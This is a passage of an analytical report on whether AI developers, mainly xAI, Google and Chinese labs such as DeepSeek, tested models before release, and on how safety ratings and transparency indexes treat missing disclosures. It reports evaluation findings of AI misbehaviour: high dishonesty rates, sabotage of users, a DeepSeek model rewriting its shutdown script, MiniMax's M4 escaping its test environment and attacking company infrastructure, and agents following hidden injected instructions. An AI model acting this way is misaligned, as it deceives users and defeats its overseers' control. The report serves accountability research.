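The consumer version scored even higher on the virology test, at 71%. Because of the biology results, xAI put filters on all its products to block help with biological weapons, and it did the same for chemical weapons. For cyberattacks, it relied on training and instructing the model to refuse. Citing third-party testing, it argued that Grok 4 was still weaker than a human professional at carrying out a whole attack.

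The first version of the card named the UK AI Security Institute as that third party. Within about two days, xAI removed the name but kept the claim about the test result. It didn't announce the change or update the date on the card. xAI may have had a harmless reason, but readers of the current card don't know whose testing they are relying on.

xAI states openly that it did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the materials, so AI models were unlikely to help much. One can disagree with that, but a reader at least knows that the gap means no testing. Other omissions are harder to interpret. The card has no trial with human volunteers, no test of whether the model would sabotage its users, and no test of how well it can automate AI research. It also has little on elicitation. xAI says that it gave the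 model tools for the hacking challenges, for instance, but not how many attempts it allowed.

In the card, xAI gives no test dates. It also doesn't say whether it tested the final model or an earlier version, which might have helped to date the tests.

### Which side the card supports

The card supports Hendrycks's limited statement that xAI had run dangerous capability evaluations. Some of these evaluations measure knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Grok 4 could have been released untested only if xAI ran all of them after July 9.

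That is possible, since multiple-choice tests don't take long to run. But Hendrycks had made his statement by July 17, so if it was accurate, at least some testing took place before the launch or in the eight days after it. xAI would also have had little trouble getting suitable tests, because Hendrycks had co-written at least three of those in the card, including the virology test.

However, xAI's Grok 4 model card does not state that the company evaluated the model before release. The company's next card, dated six days later, states that xAI evaluated that model "prior to release", and so does the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September. If xAI had finished the Grok 4 tests before launch, it had good reason to say so after weeks of criticism on this point. The omission may have been an oversight, since the Grok 4 card was the company's first. The most likely explanation is probably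 that xAI ran some of the capability tests before launch and the rest afterwards, but there is little public evidence for this.

The refusal results are even weaker evidence of how Grok 4 behaved in July. xAI says they are for the versions "now available to our customers", and credits much of the improvement to the system prompt, the instructions it gives the model before each conversation. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and xAI had already done so after the launch. Users had noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", a name that an earlier Grok had given itself. The near-zero rate of harmful answers may therefore come from a much safer product than the one released on July 9.

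These incidents also suggest that xAI had not tested ordinary use very thoroughly, since asking a chatbot its surname takes no expert knowledge. They don't show that xAI had skipped dangerous capability evaluations, which look for different problems.

xAI evidently thought the results called for more safeguards, since it added filters in response, but the model card doesn't state when this happened. If xAI knew the biology scores before launch, readers would want to know whether the filters were working on the first day. If it learned them later, xAI released the model without knowing that it could beat human experts at troubleshooting virology experiments.

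xAI published more results for Grok 4 the following spring. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares the newer model with Grok 4 in an automated audit, which tests models in detailed scenarios meant to draw out misbehavior. Grok 4 acted against the user in 23% of the relevant sabotage scenarios and against xAI in 12%. xAI built the audit on a tool from 2026, so these tests must have come after Grok 4's release.

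### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, also without a model card, and published one in mid-April. It said that the March version was an experimental release and that it had already done safety testing. The "experimental" label should not count for much, because people outside Google could use the model. Any testing that was supposed to come before release should have been finished by then.

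Google's claim to have tested was easier to believe than xAI's, because Google had published safety results for earlier models and its delay was half as long. Marks, a researcher at Google's competitor Anthropic, also accepted that Google assessed its models before deployment. Marks had no obvious reason to flatter Google, but would not normally have seen its internal work. Google's model card omitted some details, such as the method for its deception tests, so someone who read only the card would have underestimated how much Google had documented. For both companies, the public still largely had to trust the company's word about when the testing took place.

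### Grok Code Fast 1, a bad result that xAI published

In the same week as the Grok 4 card, xAI published a finished version of its safety framework, then called the Risk Management Framework. The framework allowed xAI to deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was "less than 1 out of 2".

MASK uses about 1,000 questions to measure whether a model will lie under pressure. Testers give the model a reason to lie, for example by having it play a spokesperson for a company with something to hide, and record its answer. They then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to learn what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model with a 50% rate didn't necessarily answer the other half truthfully.

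Grok 4 scored 43%, which is within the limit, but the next model exceeded it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated August 26, reports a rate of 71.9% for that model, a fast, cheap one meant for programming. xAI announced it two days later, in a post that TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1* reproduces.

xAI almost certainly ran the tests before the release. According to the card, which predates the announcement, xAI ran the honesty test on the final version and the dangerous capability evaluations on a nearly final one. The use of a nearly final version also suggests that those evaluations came before the release, because a company has little reason to test such a version once the finished one is out.

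xAI gave two reasons for going ahead. Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous capability it measured, so xAI judged the overall risk of misuse or loss of control to be low. And because the model was for coding, xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the MASK result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It thought that the high rate might come partly from its safety training, which teaches the model to answer anything that doesn't show a clear intent to do harm.

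The scores support the first reason. The model got 28.7% on the virology test, less than half of Grok 4's score but still above the human experts. It solved 22.5% of the hacking challenges, while Grok 4 solved 43%. But a model's weakness in virology is little evidence of whether it will deceive its users.

The second reason is less convincing, because xAI says in the same card that customers can use the model as a general-purpose chatbot. Honesty also matters in a coding agent, which might claim to have fixed a bug when it hasn't. xAI later built its own test for this, FalseClaimBench, and included it in a 2026 card.

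Neither reason addresses the framework's limit, which the card doesn't mention and which made no exception for coding models. Read plainly, xAI's rule barred deploying the model, and the company deployed it about a week after publishing the rule. There is a decent case for changing the rule, because a model that plays along with an obvious role isn't really lying, which would make MASK a poor measure. But xAI would have needed to change the rule before the release.

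The next model, Grok 4 Fast, came close to the same problem. It can answer with or without reasoning first, and xAI reported dishonesty rates of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. Adding an instruction to be truthful cut these to 21% and 54%, which left the rate without reasoning still above 50%. xAI did not include the instruction in its own system prompt, but recommended that developers who particularly needed truthful answers add it and keep reasoning on.

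Grok Code Fast 1 is a clearer case than Grok 4 of a company releasing a model that failed the company's own test, and outsiders know about the failure only because xAI published the result. If companies were judged by counting published model cards, xAI would get full credit for Grok Code Fast 1 and none for Grok 4 on its launch day.

### xAI's cards in 2026

Since August 2025, xAI has published model cards fairly regularly. By November it was reusing its refusal test across models, according to its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). xAI also replaced its earlier safety framework with a new one (xAI, 2025), last updated on December 30, which it says complies with California's new law. On its undated *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the company now does business as SpaceXAI.

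| Model | Release | Date on card | What the card says about when xAI tested | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | Nothing | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 28, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | Before release | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | September 19, 2025 | Before release | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.20 | By April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | Throughout training | 27% (modified test) |
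| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | No dates; mostly the final version | 0.67% (new grading) |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026, revised August 17 | No dates; mostly the final version | 1.90% (new grading) |

The Grok 4.20 card is a clear improvement on Grok 4's. Besides the automated audit, xAI describes how external evaluators, whom it doesn't name, tested an early version of the model for refusals and deceptive behavior. The card also includes unflattering results, such as a 33% success rate for attempts to hijack the model with instructions hidden in its working material, up from 2% for Grok 4 on the same benchmark. The model was already public when xAI wrote the card, but the company says it tested the model during development, which it never said about Grok 4.

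Grok 4.5 also launched without a report, but the delay was shorter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on July 8, and Park (2026) noted in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that there was no model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14. Since the company usually published cards by then, the six-day gap is only weak evidence of skipped testing and could simply be the time it took to finish writing.

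In the card, SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of AI research tasks. According to Park, GPT-5.6 only became generally available on July 9, the day after Axios reported the Grok launch. Unless SpaceXAI had early access to GPT-5.6, it must have run the comparison after releasing Grok 4.5. Outsiders can sometimes use details like this to date a test when the company hasn't, but the late comparison doesn't mean that the safety tests were late too.

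SpaceXAI changed how it grades dishonesty between Grok 4.20, which had a rate of 27%, and Grok 4.5, which had a rate of 0.67%. It no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That may well be a fairer test, but the new figures aren't comparable with the old ones or with the 50% limit. SpaceXAI also describes the result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", which would mean that a score like that of Grok Code Fast 1 no longer blocks a release by itself.

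SpaceXAI announced the release of Grok 4.6 on August 12 in *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same date. The card reports that outside evaluators tested a version without safeguards and confirmed the company's own findings on cyberattacks. It also reports that the model scored below the framework's thresholds on hazardous biology and chemistry. Five days later, SpaceXAI corrected four sets of results in the card, including those for dishonesty and self-harm.

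But Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026), an article on a minor news site, says that Grok 4.6 came out without a card, as Grok 4.5 had. Either Forkast missed the card, or SpaceXAI put it online later than the date on its cover. A copy of the company's website saved on launch day would show whether the card was there.

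## Do Chinese developers test models without publishing the results?

Chinese developers almost certainly run many safety tests they never publish, because Chinese rules require a safety assessment before a chatbot opens to the public. Those tests mostly check whether a model will produce banned or offensive content. There is far less evidence that the companies tested for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before late 2026.

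### The count of 857 releases

xAI eventually published cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.5, so outsiders could at least search them for clues about when the tests took place. Most Chinese models have no such document. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story about the review, only 31 releases had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model.

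Antipov (2026), in the Russian news article *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, explains that to count, a developer had to have published concrete results for a particular version of a model, on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement about taking safety seriously would not qualify.

| Published safety results | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
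| After launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Timing not given | 6 | 0.7% |
| No matching result, but apparently some safety disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The six and the 13 are what remain after subtracting the figures Antipov reports. The median delay for the 16 late releases was 42 days, the same as xAI's delay with Grok 4, and the longest was 349 days.

Of the nine documents published by launch, only four described how the model behaved in safety tests. Few of the documents dealt with severe risks. Only three covered cyberattack or biological capabilities, and the one for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment.

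The total of 857 almost certainly includes many minor variants. It averages about 95 releases per company, or one every three weeks since the start of 2021, and no company trains a new flagship that often. Developers often release a model in several sizes, and if they publish test results only for the largest, SemiAnalysis's rule seems to count the smaller ones as having no results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro would fail the same rule, although OpenAI published a card for a closely related model. Counting from 2021 also raises the total, since AI companies only began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023.

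If only one release in ten was a substantially new model, or 86 in total, and every published result belonged to one of them, then 36% of the new models would have a result and about 10% would have had one at launch. The launch figure would be ten times the headline share, but nine in ten new models would still have come out without published results. The early starting date can't explain the figure for reasoning models either. Nearly all of these models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are recent, yet 93% of their releases have no published results.

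China Economic Review and Antipov both point out that the companies could have tested privately. Because these companies so rarely publish results, outsiders need evidence other than the count to tell how often they did. For example, if the companies tested half of the 857 models before launch, they tested about half of the 848 released without results (420 of them).

### What Chinese rules require before launch

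Hogue-Spears writes in *Compliance Week* that China's pre-release rules date to 2023, three years before the US government put together its own controls for the most capable models. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, keeps a list of AI services that have completed the required filing.

ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes what a company needs to get on the list. It must write a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, covering the sources of its training data and the security measures it has taken. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 risk categories, including political sensitivity, violence and discrimination. Its model must give acceptable answers to a long series of sensitive questions. The Wall Street Journal put the question bank at 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

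Companies had made more than 6,000 filings by the time ChinaTalk wrote about them. Alibaba had 67 products and algorithms on the list, Huawei had ten and DeepSeek had three. So when one of these companies opens a chatbot to the Chinese public and publishes nothing about safety, it very likely ran some safety tests first. It has already written a long report for the regulator and has no obvious need to publish another.

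These tests cover content security, which means keeping a model from producing text that the authorities consider illegal or harmful. They check whether the finished product, with all its filters, refuses questions about banned subjects. In a dangerous capability evaluation, testers might instead remove the safeguards and measure whether the model can find an unknown software flaw. A model could answer all 70,000 questions acceptably and still be very good at hacking. The list of blocked terms also does little to prevent misuse of a downloadable model, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out.

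Even for content security, a filing doesn't prove that a company tested each version. DeepSeek has released more versions than its three filings, since V3 and R1 each had at least one update. Some downloadable models may not need a filing. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* reports that researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba described the filing system as growing fast but opaque to developers, and warned that its exemptions for open-source AI could pose risks. Many of the models in SemiAnalysis's count are probably downloadable, so the filing system may have missed many of them.

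Chinese regulators have written about severe risks. In September 2026 a standards committee, TC260, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which mentions models that improve themselves, deceive the people testing them or escape from isolated environments. But according to Antipov, the framework sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models, and developers have no legal duty to test for dangerous capabilities. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building their own safety benchmark. The concerns Chen names are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

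Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, has said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It relies mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting promptly to the government. A company could therefore have privately told officials about a dangerous capability. This makes a filing strong evidence that a company ran content tests, but almost no evidence about whether it tested for severe risks.

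### Tests by institutes outside the companies

Much of what the public knows about the safety of Chinese models comes from outside testers. In China, the most regular tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank. It released its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

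A later ChinAI issue, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, describes a round of tests from July 2025 that covered 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". The tests measured how safely the models handle coding, which may be closer to cyber risk than a bank of political questions is.

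CAICT leaves the model's name out of most of its reported results, so they are of little use to someone choosing between Qwen and GLM. For example, it wrote that attacks meant to draw out harmful content had tripled one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers, but it did not say whose model it was. One exception is DeepSeek's R1, which CAICT and the payments company Ant Group tested together. They found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content-security risk.

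Companies take part voluntarily. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited them to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and public results. An annual round can't check every model before launch. R1, for instance, had been public since January 2025. A CAICT result therefore shows that somebody tested a model, and perhaps that the developer cooperated, but not that the developer had tested it before release.

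Other Chinese researchers have tested for severe risks and published what they found. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) is a technical report on severe risks from general-purpose models. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had earlier warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight, and singled out versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. In late November 2026, Concordia AI, a safety organization that works with the laboratory, tested whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with its own shutdown. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards, and in 12% with them.

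These studies weaken one innocent explanation, that Chinese developers didn't know how to run such tests. By 2025 at the latest, researchers in Shanghai were running them on DeepSeek's models.

### DeepSeek before December 2026

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without a safety report. Singer (2025) wrote that month about voluntary safety promises by Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. Singer also noted that an earlier DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak and had reportedly given a user a recipe for methamphetamine.

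DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published safety results for it that September, in the supplement to a paper in *Nature*. This shows that DeepSeek had safety results by September, but not that it had them when it released the model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company item by item on what it discloses, draws on the supplement. A few months after the paper, the Future of Life Institute listed dangerous capability evaluations and still found none for R1 in any area.

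DeepSeek has also published a general explanation of its technology, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, which it presents as a way to help people use the models and avoid misusing them. Chow reported in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the company used the document to warn of hallucinations and abuse, as Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry. Such a warning is useful to users, but it isn't a test result and wouldn't count as one under SemiAnalysis's rule.

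The most direct evidence of unpublished testing for severe risks is a 2025 South China Morning Post story based on unnamed sources. Chang and Hsiao summarize the story in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The sources said DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks, including risks to public safety, but had not released the results. They did not give the evaluation's scope or date, and DeepSeek did not comment.

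Sarah Sun, who runs the nonprofit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, gave Chang and Hsiao a reason for such secrecy. American companies publish risk assessments partly because these help them raise money, Sun argued, whereas a Chinese company that describes its model as risky will struggle with regulators and investors. If Sun is right, a Chinese company that tests thoroughly is more likely than an American one to stay silent about it.

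*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous source who claimed that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release but doesn't talk about it. But the post puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art evaluations of this kind at less than one in five. That estimate is compatible with the newspaper story, since DeepSeek could have run a few basic tests. The anonymous source may also be one of the newspaper's sources, so the two claims shouldn't count as independent evidence.

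The evidence that DeepSeek tested for severe risks before its 2025 releases is weaker than the evidence for Grok 4. Hendrycks's denial about Grok 4 was about as vague as the claims about DeepSeek, but he made it under his own name, and xAI published results a month later. The claims about DeepSeek are still probably enough to make some internal testing in 2025 more likely than not, though they give little indication of how good that testing was. If DeepSeek did test R1 and its successors for misuse, it doesn't seem to have acted on the results very forcefully. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams in US government tests.

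### DeepSeek's policy of December 3, 2026

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on managing severe risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The policy mainly covers when DeepSeek may release a model's weights, the files that anyone can download to run the model. DeepSeek decides this separately from whether to offer the model on its own website (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

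DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. It does this separately for each of the four risk areas, because a model that is mediocre overall might still be among the best at one dangerous task.

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety assessment |
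| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies keep on their own servers | DeepSeek analyzes it against its red lines, reduces the risks and gets approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as those frontier models | The committee approves, and DeepSeek documents a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek won't release a model if it finds the risk unacceptable. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes DeepSeek's ethics committee as newly established. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of the teams that release it.

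DeepSeek can't follow this policy without dangerous capability evaluations. To tell an L1 model from an L2 model in biology, for example, it has to measure how well its own model and the strongest open-weight model do on biological tasks. Before it releases any model openly, it also has to test that model without the filters that protect its website. So either DeepSeek already had such tests in December 2026, or it has committed to building or buying them.

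The policy is much weaker evidence about R1 and the other earlier releases, because it applies to future models and a newly established committee can hardly have approved the models that DeepSeek released in 2025. DeepSeek may have written down what its staff were already doing, which would fit the story about a secret evaluation. It may equally have had no such practices until Concordia AI's shutdown test the week before, although a week seems short for writing a 12-page policy and setting up a committee. Dated records of earlier tests would show which explanation is right.

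The policy should make DeepSeek's future silence about testing easier to interpret. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model card for each future release must include a confirmation statement that names the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for releasing the model. This is close to the one-paragraph summary that any lab could write in an afternoon. If DeepSeek publishes the statement for its next few models and then leaves it out, outsiders will have a much better reason to suspect that it skipped testing than they had with R1.

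A confirmation statement won't let outsiders judge the testing, though. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. An outsider could learn that DeepSeek tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found the margin sufficient, without learning the score or what margin the company considers sufficient.

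MiniMax was more specific about its M4 model, also from December 2026. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), the company said that during benchmark tests and training, M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. The company also said that M4 escaped from its test environment and attacked MiniMax's infrastructure, after which the company strengthened its defenses. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and planned to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. At least some of this testing must have come before the release, since the model was still in training. MiniMax has a commercial reason to make M4 sound powerful, but a company would be unlikely to invent an attack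 on its own systems.

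## How do SaferAI's ratings and transparency indexes treat missing information?

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute uses some of SaferAI's indicators in its own scorecard, the AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades for safety. SaferAI reads only a company's written safety framework and gives 0% for any practice the framework doesn't mention, even if staff follow it every day. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Agent Index are designed to measure disclosure. A low score from SaferAI or either of these two indexes is good evidence that a company has written or published little, but much weaker evidence that it has tested little.

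### What SaferAI reads

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains SaferAI's method and gives its latest scores. It rates the twelve companies that had published a framework, as they promised to do at the Seoul summit. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had made the promise but not kept it, and they got no score. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had made no such promise, got no score either. SaferAI's ranking therefore leaves out companies without a framework rather than placing them below companies with a thin one.

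SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. It sorts them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

- risk identification: how the company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit
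- risk treatment: safeguards, security and continued testing
- risk governance: who makes the decisions and who checks them

Within a dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. It scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

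In its first ratings, from October 2024, SaferAI also counted model cards and published research. Stelling and colleagues explain that this could favor large companies, which publish more, and that model cards vary in depth even within one company. They also wanted to rate lasting commitments, and a research paper may describe something a company did only once. For example, Anthropic described in 2022 how its testers searched for harmful behavior without a fixed list of risks. If a later framework doesn't mention this practice, SaferAI can't tell whether the company still follows it.

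### How an unwritten practice scores zero

To score well on the elicitation criterion, a company has to explain why its testers would draw out as much capability from a model as a realistic attacker could. OpenAI got 90% for describing several methods in expert detail. Anthropic and Microsoft each got 75% for acknowledging the need to match real attackers and listing some methods. Five companies got 0%.

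Before each release, a lab might spend a month on elicitation, removing the model's safeguards, training it further on dangerous tasks and giving it thousands of attempts at each test. If the lab's framework says only that it evaluates its models for dangerous capabilities, the lab still scores 0% on this criterion. Adding a page that describes the work might raise the score to 75% or more without any change in the testing. Another lab could copy that page into its own framework, run a one-hour multiple-choice test and get the same score.

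SaferAI's zeros seem to describe the documents accurately. METR also examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that seven covered elicitation, which is consistent with SaferAI's five zeros.

SaferAI's security scores are more debatable. xAI got 0% for its measures against model theft because its framework says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Under the wording of SaferAI's scale, a bare mention like this might have earned 10%. Amazon got the highest score, 74%, with almost three pages that name specific encryption standards. xAI surely has some security, but the two documents don't show how much better Amazon's is.

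A zero is more informative when the criterion is about a public promise, because a company can test in secret but has to publish a public promise to make it. All twelve companies got 0% for committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. At most, a company may have made a similar promise privately in a contract with an evaluator.

### The scores and what SaferAI claims for them

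In July 2025, SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak". The scores in a 2026 version of SaferAI's paper are almost the same.

| Company | July 2025 | Latest | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
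| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

The last four columns break down the latest score. Of the other seven companies, G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored highest at 24%, with a framework that SaferAI helped write. Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median for all twelve was 18%. The latest scores are partly out of date because SaferAI rated Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

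Differences of a few points mean little. G42's governance score, for instance, is 38% in the paper's tables but 42% in a passage of the text. The low scores also partly reflect a demanding standard, since a company that matched the highest score among the twelve on each criterion would still get only 51%.

xAI's score fell after it rewrote its framework. In the February 2025 draft, it had committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. In the August version, it dropped that commitment and in several places changed "would" to "may". SaferAI lowered the relevant scores, but xAI may have tested its models in the same way before and after the edit.

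Stelling and colleagues write that a low score means the framework, "taken at face value, likely describes inadequate risk ...". They acknowledge that they may underrate a company with strong internal practices and sparse documents, and overrate one that promises a lot and doesn't follow through. Without independent audits, they write, outsiders can't tell which has happened. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

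A company's promises about public reporting can differ from its practice. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 25% on this criterion because the company's framework doesn't commit it to publishing system cards. Google publishes them anyway, although the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. xAI got 75%, but it released Grok 4.5 six days before the model's card. Past launches are a better guide than these two scores to whether either company's next model will have a card on launch day.

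SaferAI still has a good reason to score written commitments. Under California's new law, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but only for commitments it has written down.

### Stanford's transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their main AI model. It has 100 indicators worth one point each, covering subjects such as training data, water use, safety and government contracts. The researchers wrote in the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), that they wanted to encourage developers to share more information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition and compares it with the earlier two.

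| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | How companies could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | They could dispute the scores that researchers gave them based on public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | They sent in their own reports, which could include new information |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Seven sent in reports, and researchers gathered public information on the other six |

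Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new procedure. On average, each company used its report to publish previously undisclosed information on 16.6 indicators. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, about half of their points came from this new information. The companies already knew the answers, so their earlier silence often didn't mean that the information didn't exist. Several companies also disclosed that they had not done certain things, such as using human workers to create training data.

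The fall to 40 in 2025 is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators, scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and changed how they treated companies that didn't cooperate. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they contacted 19 developers that year and 14 sent reports. The average of 58 covers only those 14. In 2025, they also scored six companies that had sent nothing. Three of the six, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, came last, with an average of 15. Without those three, the 2025 average would have been about 48.

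Some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta submitted a report both times and still lost 29 points, although the new indicators may account for some of that.

Very few of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition concern safety testing. Five are about risks, and another ten are about safeguards. To earn the point for one of the five risk indicators, a developer must evaluate the model's risks before release and publish the results when the model comes out. As worded, the indicator gives a lab that tested for months but published the results six weeks late the same zero as a lab that never tested.

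Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of risks and capabilities, though often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score could therefore fall entirely because of subjects other than safety. xAI got only 14 points in a year when it published at least four model cards. The 2025 edition appeared in December 2025, and there seems to be no 2026 edition yet.

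### The AI Agent Index

An AI agent is a product that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as filling in web forms or editing files, with limited human involvement. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, 1,350 in total.

Where they had no information to enter, they recorded why:

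- "None found" means that they found no public information.
- "None" means that they confirmed the thing doesn't exist.
- "Not applicable" means that the question doesn't fit the agent.

The AI Agent Index lets readers distinguish an agent that definitely had no safety evaluation from one whose developer published nothing about safety evaluations. A 0% from SaferAI or a missing point in Stanford's index doesn't show which is the case.

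Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were much more common among the safety entries, where 135 of 240 were empty. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents.

"None found" also depends on how well the researchers searched. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 198 empty entries in the index instead of 227, and known security problems for five agents instead of eight. Both versions describe the agents on the same date, so the researchers must have changed some entries between versions.

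Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries. About 23% responded in some form, and the researchers got substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A developer with unpublished tests could have mentioned them in a short email, so a failure to reply counts a little more against a developer than a missing system card does. But many companies probably ignore emails like this whether or not they have tests to mention.

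An agent can also have no safety results of its own even when its underlying model has been tested extensively. Staufer and colleagues deliberately left out tests of the underlying model. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run on OpenAI's models, for which OpenAI publishes system cards. The agent still needs separate testing because it can read a malicious web page and follow instructions hidden in it. Security researchers showed in 2025 that this could happen with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Staufer and colleagues had found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, though Perplexity had published research on preventing such attacks.

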